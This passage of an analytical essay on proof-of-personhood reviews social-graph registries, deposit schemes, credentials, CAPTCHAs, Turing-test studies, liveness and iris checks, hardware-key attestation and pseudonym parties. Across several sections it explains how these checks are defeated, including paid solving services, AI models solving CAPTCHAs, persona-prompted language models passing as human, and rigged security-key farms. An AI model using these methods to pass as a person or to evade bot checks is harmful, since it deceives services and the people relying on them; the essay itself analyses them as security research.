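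In simplified form, the algorithm gives points to the seeds, and in each round every account divides its points equally among its contacts. Suppose there are 100 honest accounts and 100 fakes, each with ten contacts, and 1,000 points have already spread evenly among the honest accounts. If only two links join the honest accounts to the fakes, then after five rounds each fake has about 0.1 points and each honest account has about 9.9, so the two groups are easy to separate. If there are 100 such links, each fake has about 3.4 points and each honest account has 6.6. The algorithm stops early because, with enough rounds, the points would spread evenly across all the accounts.

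The algorithm is therefore good at finding a thousand invented people who mostly know each other, but much worse at finding one real person with two accounts, one for her friends from work and the other for her friends from church. People in both groups have met her, and none of them has lied. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* raises this problem and reports that, as of 2020, there was no evidence that networks of this kind could resist several methods of attack at once. At the time, BrightID had only 556 users with a positive score, and its founding team chose the operators who ran the registry, so it still had an authority of sorts.

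Duniter, a currency network based mainly in France, requires each newcomer to get vouchers from five members. If each member could vouch for one newcomer a week, five colluders could admit one fake account in the first week. Once they controlled ten accounts, they could admit two a week, and after a year they would have more than 40,000 accounts. Duniter also requires newcomers to be within five links of well-connected "referent members", which limits how far such a chain can extend. As a result, the network grows slowly, and it had 2,801 currency holders in September 2020, after seven years.

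Circles, a basic-income currency, limits the damage from fakes instead of trying to find them all. Each account issues its own coins, and other people accept those coins only if they have chosen to trust that account. If Bob trusts a fake, the fake's owner can swap its coins for the better ones Bob holds, so Bob bears most of the loss. This works for money but not for elections, because a vote count includes every account, and a fake that only Bob trusts would still cancel out a stranger's vote.

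### Deposits and challenges

In Proof of Humanity, a registry designed by the dispute-resolution project Kleros, applicants submit a photo, a short biography and a video of themselves, and an existing member vouches for them by putting down a deposit. Anyone who thinks an applicant is fake or already registered can challenge the application, and online jurors decide the case. If the challenger wins, they collect the deposit, and the member who vouched is removed from the registry.

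Suppose the deposit is $100, a fake account earns $20 a month for a year, and the cheat gets the deposit back if nobody objects. An undetected fake then earns $240, and one that challengers catch immediately loses $100, so cheating is profitable unless challengers catch more than about 71% of fakes. If checking each profile takes a dollar's worth of time, a $100 bounty covers the work only while more than one profile in a hundred is fake. When fakes are rarer than that, challengers have no financial reason to keep looking. A bigger deposit makes cheating less profitable and allows a bigger bounty, but it also keeps out honest applicants who can't find anyone willing to risk that much money on them.

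To spot someone who is already registered, a challenger also has to compare the new face with the old ones, so strangers must be able to see the faces. The jurors can cheat, too. Kleros draws them from people who have staked its token, so someone who bought enough of the token could influence who counts as human.

Humanity DAO, an earlier registry whose members voted on applicants' social media profiles, opened in May 2019 and grew to around 640 members. According to its founder, it suffered repeated attacks, one of which changed its code so that applying became prohibitively expensive. It closed in January 2020. An attacker can therefore ruin a register of people by blocking new applicants, without adding any fake ones.

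In Upala, which had a working prototype in 2020, members belong to groups that share a pool of money. Each member can take a fixed amount from the pool, but anyone who does so permanently loses their identity. If Carla could take $50 but hasn't, her identity is presumably worth more than $50 to her. A service can treat this amount as her score, an estimate of what it would cost an attacker to get an account like hers. But wealthy people can get a high score more easily, and in a panic everybody might take the money at once.

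### Credentials and the honest issuer

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford, don't pick one of these authorities. They define a personhood credential as a digital certificate showing that its issuer "believes" the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from that issuer. They require each issuer to give a person at most one credential and to limit theft and transfer in some way. They also require that nobody can trace a holder's activity from one service to another, even if the services and the issuer collude.

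The cryptography that provides this privacy is strong, but it applies only after the issuer has signed a credential. If an official enrols someone who doesn't exist, the credential passes every check that a genuine one would. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer could exploit weaknesses in its own system to create fraudulent credentials, or could become less trustworthy over time, and they suggest independent audits. But the privacy makes fraud harder to trace. If a thousand accounts on a website behave suspiciously, the website can't tell whether their credentials all came from the same office on the same afternoon.

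Some proposals include several issuers so that no single institution has too much power. A person could then hold several credentials, up to a limit. How a website combines these credentials affects both access and security. Suppose two issuers each enrol 90% of the population, independently of each other. A website that accepts either credential can admit 99% of people, but a cheat only has to corrupt one issuer. If the website requires both, a cheat has to corrupt both issuers, but only 81% of people can be admitted.

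*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea mathematically. It describes "ideal functionalities", imaginary referees that carry out a task perfectly, and gives efficient protocols that achieve the same result without a referee. In proofs of this type, cryptographers show that an attacker can do no more against the real protocol than against the referee.

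Their framework uses personhood credentials, which "trusted authorities" issue as evidence that someone is unique, and "verifiable relationship credentials", which people give each other as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. The proofs therefore assume that the authorities can be trusted, which is what a suspicious user would most like to know. According to OpenVTC's technical specification, *Relationship Credential (VRC)*, a relationship credential doesn't by itself provide assurance of personhood, and its value depends partly on the reputations of the people involved.

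Other designs divide the work among several computers. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry for voting and similar uses in which a group of servers jointly performs a secret calculation for each applicant. If a registry published everyone's identity number scrambled with a known formula, anyone could scramble every possible number and look for matches. In this design the formula needs a secret key and each server has only part of it, so no single server can do this. The servers reduce how much people have to trust the bookkeeping, but the applicant still arrives with a credential that one issuer has checked and signed.

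### Who verifies the verifier?

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* argues that designers should stop hiding human judgement and build systems around it. But replacing an official with a crowd still leaves the question of who vouches for the crowd. BrightID starts by accepting the word of its seeds, Duniter that of its referent members, and Proof of Humanity that of its jurors.

A verifier can still be open to checks. An auditor could pick 300 accounts at random from an issuer's records and ask the holders to come in. If all 300 accounts belong to real people, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the issuer's accounts belong to nobody. This would catch an issuer that invents people on a large scale, but it would hardly ever catch someone with two accounts. A sample of 300 from a million is unlikely to include both, and if it includes only one, she can turn up for it.

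Many people in the field believe that no system can fully achieve three goals together: one account per person, privacy, and independence from any central authority. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* calls this the "Decentralized Identity Trilemma". Its evidence is that seven projects each fell short of at least one goal, but this is a small sample of young systems and does not prove that the goals conflict. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* grades many more approaches against four goals, but it describes its method as an "informal analysis".

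Douceur proved that two of the goals conflict under his assumptions, because a large network of machines can't limit fakes without an authority. His lemmas don't address privacy. Once people have their credentials, a service can limit accounts and still protect privacy by using nullifiers, one-use markers that stop someone from using a credential twice at the same service. Those two goals conflict more at enrolment, where somebody has to compare each newcomer with everyone who enrolled before.

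A proof of the full three-way trade-off would have to cover every way of learning about people, including meeting them, which Douceur deliberately excluded. Pseudonym parties may be the closest thing to a counterexample, but they require everyone to attend in person on the same day.

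## Testing for a human at a distance

Pseudonym parties work because participants attend in person. Most online services never meet their users, and instead check them through a chat, a puzzle, a selfie or a video call, so the verifier receives only data.

As with signatures, identical data gets the same verdict, so data that passes when a human sends it also passes when a program does. A test of this kind therefore cannot be impossible for a machine to pass, and it works as long as producing an acceptable answer takes a program a lot of resources and a person very little effort.

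The first CAPTCHAs asked users to copy distorted text. Five letters or digits allow about 60 million combinations, so random guessing almost never worked, but the puzzles became useless once programs could read the text. A verifier can ask a new question each time to rule out recorded answers, and set a deadline to rule out slow programs. Neither measure stops a program that answers new questions quickly.

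Digital signatures also depend on the unproved assumption that certain calculations are too hard to reverse. But an honest signer has a secret that a forger lacks, and if computers get faster, engineers can lengthen the key without the signer noticing. Someone proving that she is human has no such secret, and a longer puzzle takes more of her time.

### Conversation

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 such games with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The judge chatted with the person and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes.

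The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With that instruction, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% of its games. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. Judges did notice weak opponents, choosing ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59%.

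If a website used this test to verify humans and admitted only the winners, each wrong judgment would let in a program and turn away a real person. It would have turned away 73% of the humans who competed against GPT-4.5.

The judges were lay people, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that experts, or judges with money at stake, might do better. Judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate, but few tried this, and developers can train models to cope with it. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel! (2026)* describes a smaller experiment in which 17 people and 19 language models chatted in mixed groups and all judged one another. Participants again took some models for humans. Because programs can pass as human in these games, a short chat is nearly worthless as a way to admit only humans.

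Programs have had more trouble imitating speech. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers talking to nine speech systems available in 2025, and asked 397 people to listen to these and other recordings and say whether the second speaker was human. Listeners took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for machines in 13% of the English recordings and 30% of the Chinese ones. The systems' pronunciation and logic were close to human, but their rhythm was too regular and they seldom paused for breath or said "um". Developers can work on these faults, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

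Human judges are also slow. At five minutes per applicant, one judge can check 96 people in an eight-hour day. Li and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf AI models as judges and found them unreliable, but a model they trained for the job did well. A website that uses a trained model as a judge has to keep retraining it as the imitations improve.

### Faces on a screen

In a remote face check, the applicant usually submits a selfie or a short video. A liveness check adds a request, such as to turn the head, while software looks for signs of a photo, a mask or a screen. A cheat can show the camera one of these, or send the software fake images that never passed through a camera. Better image analysis helps detect masks and photos. But if the cheat replaces the camera's output with a good enough synthetic video, the verifier can't detect it from the images and needs other evidence that a real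 camera took them. That evidence usually comes from the phone, so the verifier has to trust the phone's maker.

Software that detects synthetic video also has to let real people through. Suppose it stops 98% of fakes and wrongly rejects 2% of real applicants. With unlimited attempts, a cheat gets through after 50 tries on average, but if everyone gets only one attempt, the service turns away 20,000 of every million honest applicants. A cheat who has a copy of the software can also test fakes privately and submit only those that pass.

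People don't reliably detect AI agents either, at least when nobody has warned them. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset (2026)* describes live video calls in which participants weren't told at the outset that they were talking to an AI agent. Some realised within 30 seconds because of its voice, its movements or the look of its office. One noticed that it kept repeating her phrasing. Others never realised, including a participant who noticed glitches but didn't become suspicious. Someone looking for a fake would presumably do better, but people joining a work call don't usually expect one.

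### Puzzles and the people who sell answers

A CAPTCHA replaces the human judge with a puzzle that a computer can mark. The oldest way around it is to pay people to solve the puzzles. By 2010, Porcelli recounts, people were reselling this labour for as little as a dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs.

The market still exists, and its services now combine hired people with programs. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these services on websites the researchers had built. The services had a 100% success rate against checks that set a puzzle. They charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles, so getting 100,000 fake accounts past a puzzle costs between $10 and $500.

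The services did much worse against Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each visit from 0 to 1 based on how the visitor's browser behaves, without setting a puzzle. Websites typically admit visitors who score at least 0.5. The seven services succeeded only 23% of the time on average. Background scoring is now common. The researchers found one of four major bot checks on 35,786 popular websites, and two thirds of those sites used v3.

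However, the score seemed to depend mainly on whether the visitor had an established Google account and a browser with some history. AI agents that had failed the check passed once they had both. A browser's history is evidence that somebody has used it, but the owner can also let a program use it. The check may rate someone with a new computer and no Google account as less likely to be human than that program.

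General-purpose AI models can also solve many puzzles without a special service. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on ten types of CAPTCHA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90%, while the others ranged from 9% to 74%. Four of the eight copied distorted text perfectly. Scores fell when the researchers surrounded the puzzles with distracting web content, and fell further when they also checked whether the clicks and drags were consistent with someone working out the answer. That second check makes the required string longer, because it must include a believable record of mouse movements along with the answer. This makes the test harder for now, but a program can learn to produce that record too.

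### The Human Challenge Oracle

A cheat who pays for one puzzle solution at sign-up can keep the account for years. In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose giving every account a fresh challenge in each period, with a deadline of a few seconds. Accounts that don't pass become inactive. Each challenge is tied to one account, so nobody can reuse its answer for another.

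Suppose a cheat has m human helpers, and each can solve at most τ challenges per period. If programs can't solve the challenges, the cheat can keep at most m × τ accounts active. Keeping s accounts therefore takes at least s/τ helpers in every period, and the labor required grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to how long the cheat keeps them.

This follows from the assumptions, two of which matter most. The first is that programs nearly always fail the challenges. If a program passes 90% of the time, a cheat with 1,000 accounts and no helpers keeps about 900 of them through the first period. Maleki and colleagues compare this assumption to the hardness assumptions in cryptography. They accept that it could stop holding as AI improves, and suggest switching to new kinds of challenge when that happens.

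The second assumption is that τ is small. If the period is a day and a challenge takes six seconds, one worker can solve about 4,800 in an eight-hour shift, so each account needs about 1/4,800 of a worker's shift. At a dollar per thousand answers, keeping 1,000 accounts active with one challenge a day would cost $365 a year, or 37 cents per account. Making everyone answer at the same moment, as the cryptocurrency Idena does with its timed puzzles, would bring τ down to one or two.

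To test the first assumption, the researchers recruited 30 people aged 18 to 45 and gave each 20 challenges of every type. They also gave challenges of the same types to publicly available AI models, which they didn't name. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, September 2026) reports new tests of two of the four types on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

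| Challenge | People, January | AI models, January | AI models, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a distorted picture | 92% | 12% | 97–100% |
| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 18% | 75–78% |
| Speak or move as instructed | 100% | About 0% | Not tested |
| Follow moving targets | 95% | About 0% | Not tested |

The models tested in September had eight seconds to match each picture and took between 2.3 and 3.6 seconds on average, while the people tested in January took 6.2. These times aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had rebuilt the challenges with simple geometric shapes and did not test people on the new version. But the models all dated from 2024 or 2025, so it would be surprising if the stronger models of late 2026 did worse.

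The two types that the researchers didn't retest had looked the safest, but the models' near-zero scores on them in January may be poor evidence of how hard the tasks are. The researchers used the models through standard interfaces, which gave the models no obvious way to speak or follow a moving object. One example task is to read a random phrase aloud within a few seconds. Li and colleagues found that speech systems already pronounce words accurately, and a phrase that short leaves little room for the odd rhythm that gave them away in conversation.

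By September, the researchers had dropped the claim that the challenges favour people. They argued instead that any solver, human or not, can answer only so many challenges before the deadline. They estimated that a cheat would need 334 AI sessions running at once to keep 1,000 accounts active. That is a real obstacle, and it still grows with the number of accounts. But computing power can overcome it, as with the puzzles in Douceur's model, so a cheat with more computers gets more accounts.

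### Would harder puzzles help?

Designers can look for tasks that machines still do badly. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs (2026)* offers 27 new formats aimed at weaknesses observed in AI models. But Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *TuringSpace* that models fail several of these partly because they see only still screenshots, which can't convey animation or the right moment to click. An agent that could watch video might overcome that handicap without reasoning any better.

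Ding and colleagues made 125 puzzles that require spatial reasoning but use neither motion nor time limits. In one, the player has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles and took 33 seconds on average. The best of the 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3%, and the best model with downloadable weights solved 32%.

A gap of 20 points is large for a benchmark but small for a test that has to keep programs out. Since people fail about one puzzle in 17, a website has to allow a second attempt. With two attempts at randomly chosen puzzles, people would get in 99.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 93% of the time. Requiring several correct answers in a row would keep out more programs but also more people. When the researchers set three versions of each puzzle, GPT-6 Astra solved all three for 58% of the puzzles, and people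 for only 85%.

The gap may also close quickly. A website needs a program that can generate endless new puzzles, because cheats would memorise a fixed set, and the same program can generate training material. Ding and colleagues used theirs to make 55,000 worked solutions. Training a small model on them raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%. A cheat wouldn't normally have the website's generator, but could collect puzzles by visiting the site repeatedly.

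Harder puzzles also exclude people, starting with those who have poor sight, unsteady hands or slow reactions. Porcelli notes that puzzles have already become harder for people to solve. A blind person can't do a puzzle that requires looking at a scene and dragging things around it, however easy it is for others. A spoken version helps blind users but gives programs a second way to pass, and researchers cited by Ousat and colleagues solved spoken CAPTCHAs with ordinary speech recognition software.

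Maleki and colleagues concede in January that some of their challenges may not suit people with visual, hearing or motor impairments. Their experiment can't show how many people this would affect, because no participant was older than 45. Even these participants failed 8% of their attempts at picture matching. At that rate, a service that gave each of a million honest users one such challenge a day would have about 80,000 failures daily, a disproportionate share of them from people who find the task difficult.

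Making the test harder is therefore a poor long-term strategy. Models improve from year to year, while the range of human eyesight and reaction times stays roughly the same. Eventually a puzzle that stops the best programs also stops many people.

### Which human, and on whose behalf?

Even a puzzle solvable by every human but no program would show only that some human had answered, not which one. When a paid worker solves a CAPTCHA for a customer, the CAPTCHA correctly detects a human, but the customer gets the account and can immediately hand it to a program.

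A judge who knows someone well might be able to recognize them in conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 friends and colleagues of one of the researchers. Each judge chatted for up to ten minutes with the researcher and with an AI system that drew on ten years of the researcher's private messages, then said which was the real person. They discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules barred unrelated personal questions. The judges chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds.

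The judges could have done that well by guessing. With so few rounds, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so it can't show that the system is as convincing as the real person. In ten further rounds, other friends pretended to be the researcher and competed against the system, and the judges picked the system seven times.

Personal questions would have made the task easier, though a system with ten years of a person's messages could answer some of those too. A website's operators have no friends of a new applicant to consult and no earlier conversation to compare her answers with.

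## Testing for a human by touch and physical presence

Since programs can now answer most puzzles, some designers test for a body instead. The user touches a button, looks into a camera or turns up at a hall. But a remote verifier still receives only data from a sensor that records one narrow physical fact. Something other than a human who is awake and willing can usually produce the same reading.

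| Check | What the sensor records | What else gives the same result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touching a security key | An electrical change at a metal contact | A machine that presses the contact |
| Fingerprint or face unlock | A match with a pattern stored in the device | The owner asleep, or a relative who enrolled on the same device |
| Iris camera | The pattern of the iris | The eye of someone who died a few hours ago |
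| Iris camera with a light test | The pattern, and a pupil that shrinks | An unconscious patient |
| Scan at the exit of a closed hall | One body leaving | Someone whom a stranger paid to attend |

### A touch instead of a puzzle

Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites from attacks and bots, launched the best-known touch test in May 2021. In *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier assumed that each of 4.6 billion internet users spends 32 seconds on a CAPTCHA every ten days. His replacement for CAPTCHAs, the "Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood", used hardware security keys, small devices that plug into a computer and that people normally use as a second step when logging in.

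The check has four steps:

1. Cloudflare sends the browser a fresh challenge. It includes the time and details of the visitor's connection, so a recorded answer is useless later.
2. The visitor plugs in the key and touches it.
3. The key signs the challenge with a secret that its maker installed at the factory, and sends the maker's certificate along with the signature.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature and the certificate, and admits the visitor if it trusts that maker.

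Meunier said the whole process takes five seconds. To protect privacy, at least 100,000 keys are supposed to share each factory secret, so Cloudflare learns which batch a key belongs to but not which key it is. Cloudflare also discards the public key that the device creates for each check. One person with one security key can therefore pass a thousand times and look like a thousand visitors, so the design could replace a CAPTCHA but could not limit each person to one account.

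The signature is good evidence that a device from a trusted maker registered a touch. W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard behind the check, defines the touch as a "test of user presence", which gives a yes-or-no result and by definition cannot recognise anybody. In *CAPTCHAs, Cryptography and Personhood* (2021), an issue of his newsletter, the writer Dan Hon objected to Cloudflare's name for the check. He argued that the touch does not attest to a person and that websites really want to slow visitors down to a human pace. He suggested the name "Using Hardware Keys To Help Show You're Not A Malicious Bot" instead.

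### Machines that press the button

Hon gave the example of Bertrand Fan, an engineer who was tired of reaching for his security key and built a motorised plastic finger that pressed it on command from his computer. The sensor in such a key responds to an electrical change that a fingertip or another conductor can cause.

Meunier conceded at launch that a drinking bird, the toy that rocks back and forth and dips its beak, could pass the test if it could work the sensor. But the bird could pass no faster than the key produces signatures, and he argued that this would be slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services. Cloudflare's other defences would also stay in place.

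The comparison is less favourable than it sounds, because a person needs about 25 seconds for a typical picture puzzle, and a key rigged to answer every five seconds is faster than any single worker. A solving service is faster only because it employs many workers, and an attacker can buy many keys. In 2022 the cheapest key cost about $45, as much as 15,000 solved CAPTCHAs at around $0.003 each. At one answer every five seconds, a key would earn that back in about 21 hours. This leaves out the cost of the pressing equipment and assumes that Cloudflare doesn't notice.

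In *Building a WebAuthn Click Farm*, Luke Young used automatically triggered security keys to answer the challenge on Cloudflare's demo page. Cloudflare called the test "thoughtfully-executed" in *Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood*, but said Young's own write-up accepted that the method did not break the company's threat model, which sets out the attacks the check must withstand. In Cloudflare's view, the test showed that the check is more expensive to attack than ordinary CAPTCHAs.

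Cloudflare's defense is reasonable if the goal is to make abuse expensive. The demo page, Cloudflare Research's *This is an experiment*, was separate from the code that protects live websites, where an attacker would have met further checks. But in its reply, Cloudflare gives up the claim to personhood in the test's name, because a threat model that allows a farm of machines to pass doesn't require a person.

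A year later, Cloudflare's researchers were more cautious about the costs. In *Let The Right One In*, Whalen, Meunier and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that automated pressing of touch-only keys might be profitable, and left a full security analysis to future work. Their main countermeasure is for Cloudflare to stop accepting keys from a batch if it finds a farm using them. An attacker who had spent $4,500 on a hundred keys would lose the investment at once, but honest owners of keys from the same batch would have to go back to solving puzzles. An attacker would therefore do best to buy the most popular model, because Cloudflare would be most reluctant to block it.

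Someone who obtains a security key's factory secret can sign without touching a button. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) disclosed a flaw in older versions of the company's keys that could let an attacker recover the secret and build a fraudulent key with a valid maker's statement. The attack requires physical possession of a key, specialised equipment and considerable skill, and Yubico rated its severity moderate. Still, the website never observes the touch. It checks a certificate and relies on the maker's claim that the hardware won't sign without a touch.

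### The user study

Whalen and colleagues piloted the check with 17 Cloudflare employees, who visited one page that required a touch and another that required solving a picture puzzle. The touch took 13.5 seconds on average and the puzzle took 25.0 seconds. Fifteen of the 17 preferred the touch.

The researchers then opened a demo to the public, accepting fingerprint and face readers as well as security keys, and logged 1,896 sessions in eight days. Successful visitors took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 24.5 seconds for a sample of 8,262 picture puzzles in Cloudflare's logs. But only 919 sessions, or 48.5%, succeeded. The biggest obstacle was finding a compatible combination of device, operating system and browser. A Mac's fingerprint reader, for instance, worked in Safari but not in Chrome.

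Of the 93 visitors who answered a survey, 75% said they were likely to use the check when they could, and 60% felt confident that it preserved their privacy. The visitors were volunteers, many of whom had presumably come from Cloudflare's blog, so a broader public might find the check harder. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no record of who visited, so they could not tell how many sessions were repeat visits. Any website that uses the check to count people has the same problem.

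The study shows that a touch is quicker than a puzzle when the equipment works. It doesn't show how well the touch keeps programs out, because the researchers didn't test it against any.

### Sleeping owners

A fingerprint or face reader is harder to fool with a toy bird than a security key's touch sensor is. Later in 2021, Evans and Whalen extended Cloudflare's check to the readers built into phones and laptops (*More devices, fewer CAPTCHAs, happier users*). The fingerprint never leaves the device, which reports only that "someone correctly entered a fingerprint". The W3C standard notes that several people can register their fingers on one phone or know the same PIN, so the "same user" may be different people at different times.

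A sensor can also correctly match a person's finger or face without that person's consent. According to press reports in 2021, a court in Nanning, in southern China, jailed a man who had unlocked his ex-girlfriend's phone while she slept. He pressed her finger to the sensor, lifted her eyelids to pass the face check, and transferred about 150,000 yuan (some $23,500) from her account.

Designers can require signs that a person is awake. In 2019, the BBC found that Google's new Pixel 4 phone would unlock for a face with closed eyes, and Google later added a setting that requires open ones. The Nanning thief got past that kind of requirement by opening his victim's eyelids with his fingers. A stricter system might check whether the eyes follow a moving dot, which a sleeper can't do, but it would also reject some awake people whose eyes are paralysed.

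Reflexes are a poor test of whether someone is awake, because they can occur in unconscious people. Doctors shine a light into the eyes of comatose patients to see whether the pupils shrink, and in many patients they do. A scanner that ran the same test could detect a working brain stem, but it could not distinguish a comatose patient from a conscious user. A relative at the bedside could therefore hold the scanner to the patient's eye and pass the test.

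### Eyes after death

Sellers of iris scanners have claimed that a dead person's eye cannot fool their products. One statement quoted in *Post-mortem Human Iris Recognition* (2018) reads, "A dead person simply does not have a usable iris!" The researchers tested this by photographing eyes in a university mortuary in three sessions, the first about five hours after death. Five to seven hours after death, all four recognition programs they tried matched more than 90% of iris pairs. One program still recognised more than 70% of irises at 27 hours.

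Recognition then slowly gets worse. *Human Iris Recognition in Post-mortem Subjects* (2018) covered images taken up to 17 days after death. On images from the first 60 hours, the best program had an equal error rate of 13%, meaning that when it was set so that both error rates were equal, it wrongly rejected 13% of genuine pairs and wrongly accepted 13% of false ones. Occasional correct matches continued for almost 17 days. *Iris Recognition After Death* (2018) used images taken up to 814 hours (34 days) after death and still found some correct matches at 21 days.

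The evidence is weaker for the longest claim, a report cited in *Data-Driven Segmentation of Post-mortem Iris Images* (2018) that irises stayed viable for 34 days outdoors in winter. The report relied on the opinion of the experts who took the pictures, and nobody had run a recognition program on the pictures. Eyes outside the body seem to become unusable sooner. *Beyond Mortality* (2026) describes a study in which 17 pig eyes stopped being useful for recognition six to eight hours after death.

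These numbers may not apply directly to a bank or a voting system. The 13% figure comes from comparing later images with images taken five to seven hours after death, when the eye had already begun to change. An account would hold an image taken in life, and *Iris Recognition After Death* found that comparing live images with post-mortem ones makes false matches more likely. The experiments also tested only matching, and a scanner that checked for a pulse, warmth or a moving pupil could reject a dead eye even if its iris pattern matched. The mortuary work does show that an iris match alone doesn't establish that a person is alive.

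### The Orb's live-body check

According to the company behind World's Orb, software inside the device uses readings from visible-light and near-infrared cameras, a depth sensor and a thermal camera to decide whether a living person is in front of it. A photograph is flat, and a mask is unlikely to have the temperature pattern of a face, so a cheat has to fool several sensors at once. Feeding the Orb a synthetic video is also much harder than feeding one to a phone app, because the cheat would have to get inside a device designed to resist tampering.

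The Orb's sensors make it a much better test than a selfie, but it has the same weakness. The sensors record heat, shape and reflected light, and a good enough object could supply all three. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin raised the possibility that someone would 3D-print fake people convincing enough to pass the Orb's scan. A single success would be serious because the same method could produce any number of fakes.

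Even a check that never makes a mistake establishes only that a living body with these two irises was in front of the device for a few moments. World's design doesn't require a name, so the check doesn't identify the person. A thermal camera also can't detect whether the person understood the transaction. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that World had recruited early users in poorer countries with cash and gifts, and that some of them did not know what they had agreed to.

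### A pseudonym party, step by step

A pseudonym party uses people watching a door instead of a sensor. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford describes how such an event would run for a few hundred people.

1. Before noon, attendees gather in an enclosed lobby. Each has an app that has made a one-use token, which the phone displays as a square barcode. Nobody shows a name or a document.
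2. At noon the organisers close every entrance. Latecomers wait for the next party.
3. Attendees leave the lobby one at a time for the main event, perhaps a concert. At the exit an organiser scans one code per person, while a screen shows the list of tokens and a running count.
4. Nobody may go back into the lobby. When it is empty, the organisers publish the list, and anyone can compare its length with the number of people who came.

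Closing the doors at noon prevents anyone from collecting two tokens. Everyone who will get a token is already inside, and each person passes the exit once, so nobody has to remember faces or search a database. The tokens expire at the next party. If a second hall in another town closes its doors at the same moment, nobody can have been in both, a guarantee that machines on a network can't provide.

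A pseudonym party that runs as planned proves that there are as many tokens as there were people in the lobby, but not who they were. Ford would even let attendees wear masks and costumes.

### Who has to be trusted at the door

In a group of twenty, nobody has to be specially trusted, because everybody can watch the scanning, count heads, find their own token on the list and refuse to sign the list if it is too long. With 10,000 people, nobody can check everything. If each scan takes six seconds, a single line would take almost 17 hours, so the organisers have to run perhaps twenty lines for 50 minutes, and no attendee can watch them all. A guard could let a friend back into the lobby to get a second token. Volunteers can film the doors and count the crowd afterwards, but a count that is accurate to 1% could miss 100 extra tokens.

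Distant parties raise a harder problem, because people in one town have to trust the list from another. Corrupt organisers might add names, or fake a whole event with synthetic video of a crowd. Ford proposes a lottery that secretly sends volunteers from other towns to attend and report. If it covered one event in ten, organisers who faked an event every month would have about a 28% chance of getting through a year without a visitor. They would struggle to bribe the visitor, because they wouldn't know which stranger it was. The scheme works as long as somebody keeps the lottery honest and its results secret.

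A 2021 talk by Ford lists Encointer, a Swiss project for local digital currencies, among the in-person methods. Encointer has people meet in small groups instead of crowds. According to the project, software randomly assigns participants to meeting places, where they gather at midday and confirm one another by scanning codes. Random assignment keeps friends from forming a group to vouch for people who aren't there. If a tenth of the participants were cheats, a random group of three would consist entirely of cheats about once in a thousand times. But a cheat who could register thousands of invented newcomers would fill whole groups with them, so Encointer also limits the share of newcomers in each group. Its members then rely on the people who joined before them, much as in a vouching network.

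### Who cannot come

Requiring physical presence excludes people who can't attend. Ford names prisoners, people under authoritarian surveillance, and workers on duty at the time of the party. People confined to hospital beds would also be excluded. A single worldwide deadline would also fall at noon in one country and three in the morning in another. Ford suggests varying the time from party to party, or splitting the world into three federations of about eight time zones each. Under the second plan, a few determined people living near a border could collect a token on each side.

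He suggests "absentee participation" for people who must work during the party. They would register beforehand and agree to location tracking, with witnesses to confirm that they were elsewhere. This helps a nurse on shift, but she loses the anonymity that people at the party keep. It also brings back a tracking device, which records its own location, so the witnesses have to establish that she is with it.

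Holding parties more often reduces the loss from missing one but increases the burden on everybody. If parties are yearly, someone who misses one because of flu can be shut out of every vote for twelve months. Weekly parties reduce that to a week, but people have to turn up 52 times a year.

### Robots in the queue

Better robots barely weaken the touch test further, because a cheap motor was already enough to defeat it. They matter more at a party, because the robots of 2026 can walk and handle objects, and one could carry a code to a scanner. A guard a metre away would not mistake it for a person unless the organisers allowed masks and full costumes, which protect privacy but would weaken the check for a human body. Organisers could restore that check by having a guard shake each attendee's bare hand or look behind the mask in private.

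For now, a cheat would find it cheaper to hire people than to use robots. A humanoid robot costs thousands of dollars and would collect only one token per party, while a person could be hired for the afternoon for far less. Two hundred robots in one lobby would also raise suspicion.

### The attendee who came for the money

Ford worries more about hired attendees than fake ones. A hired attendee has one body, arrives on time and leaves with one token, and so passes every check at the door. Ford proposes that attendees hand in their phones and cameras and use a private booth, where a machine prints one real token and several false ones. The attendee knows that the first token is real but can't prove it afterwards, and could sell a buyer a false token while voting with the real one.

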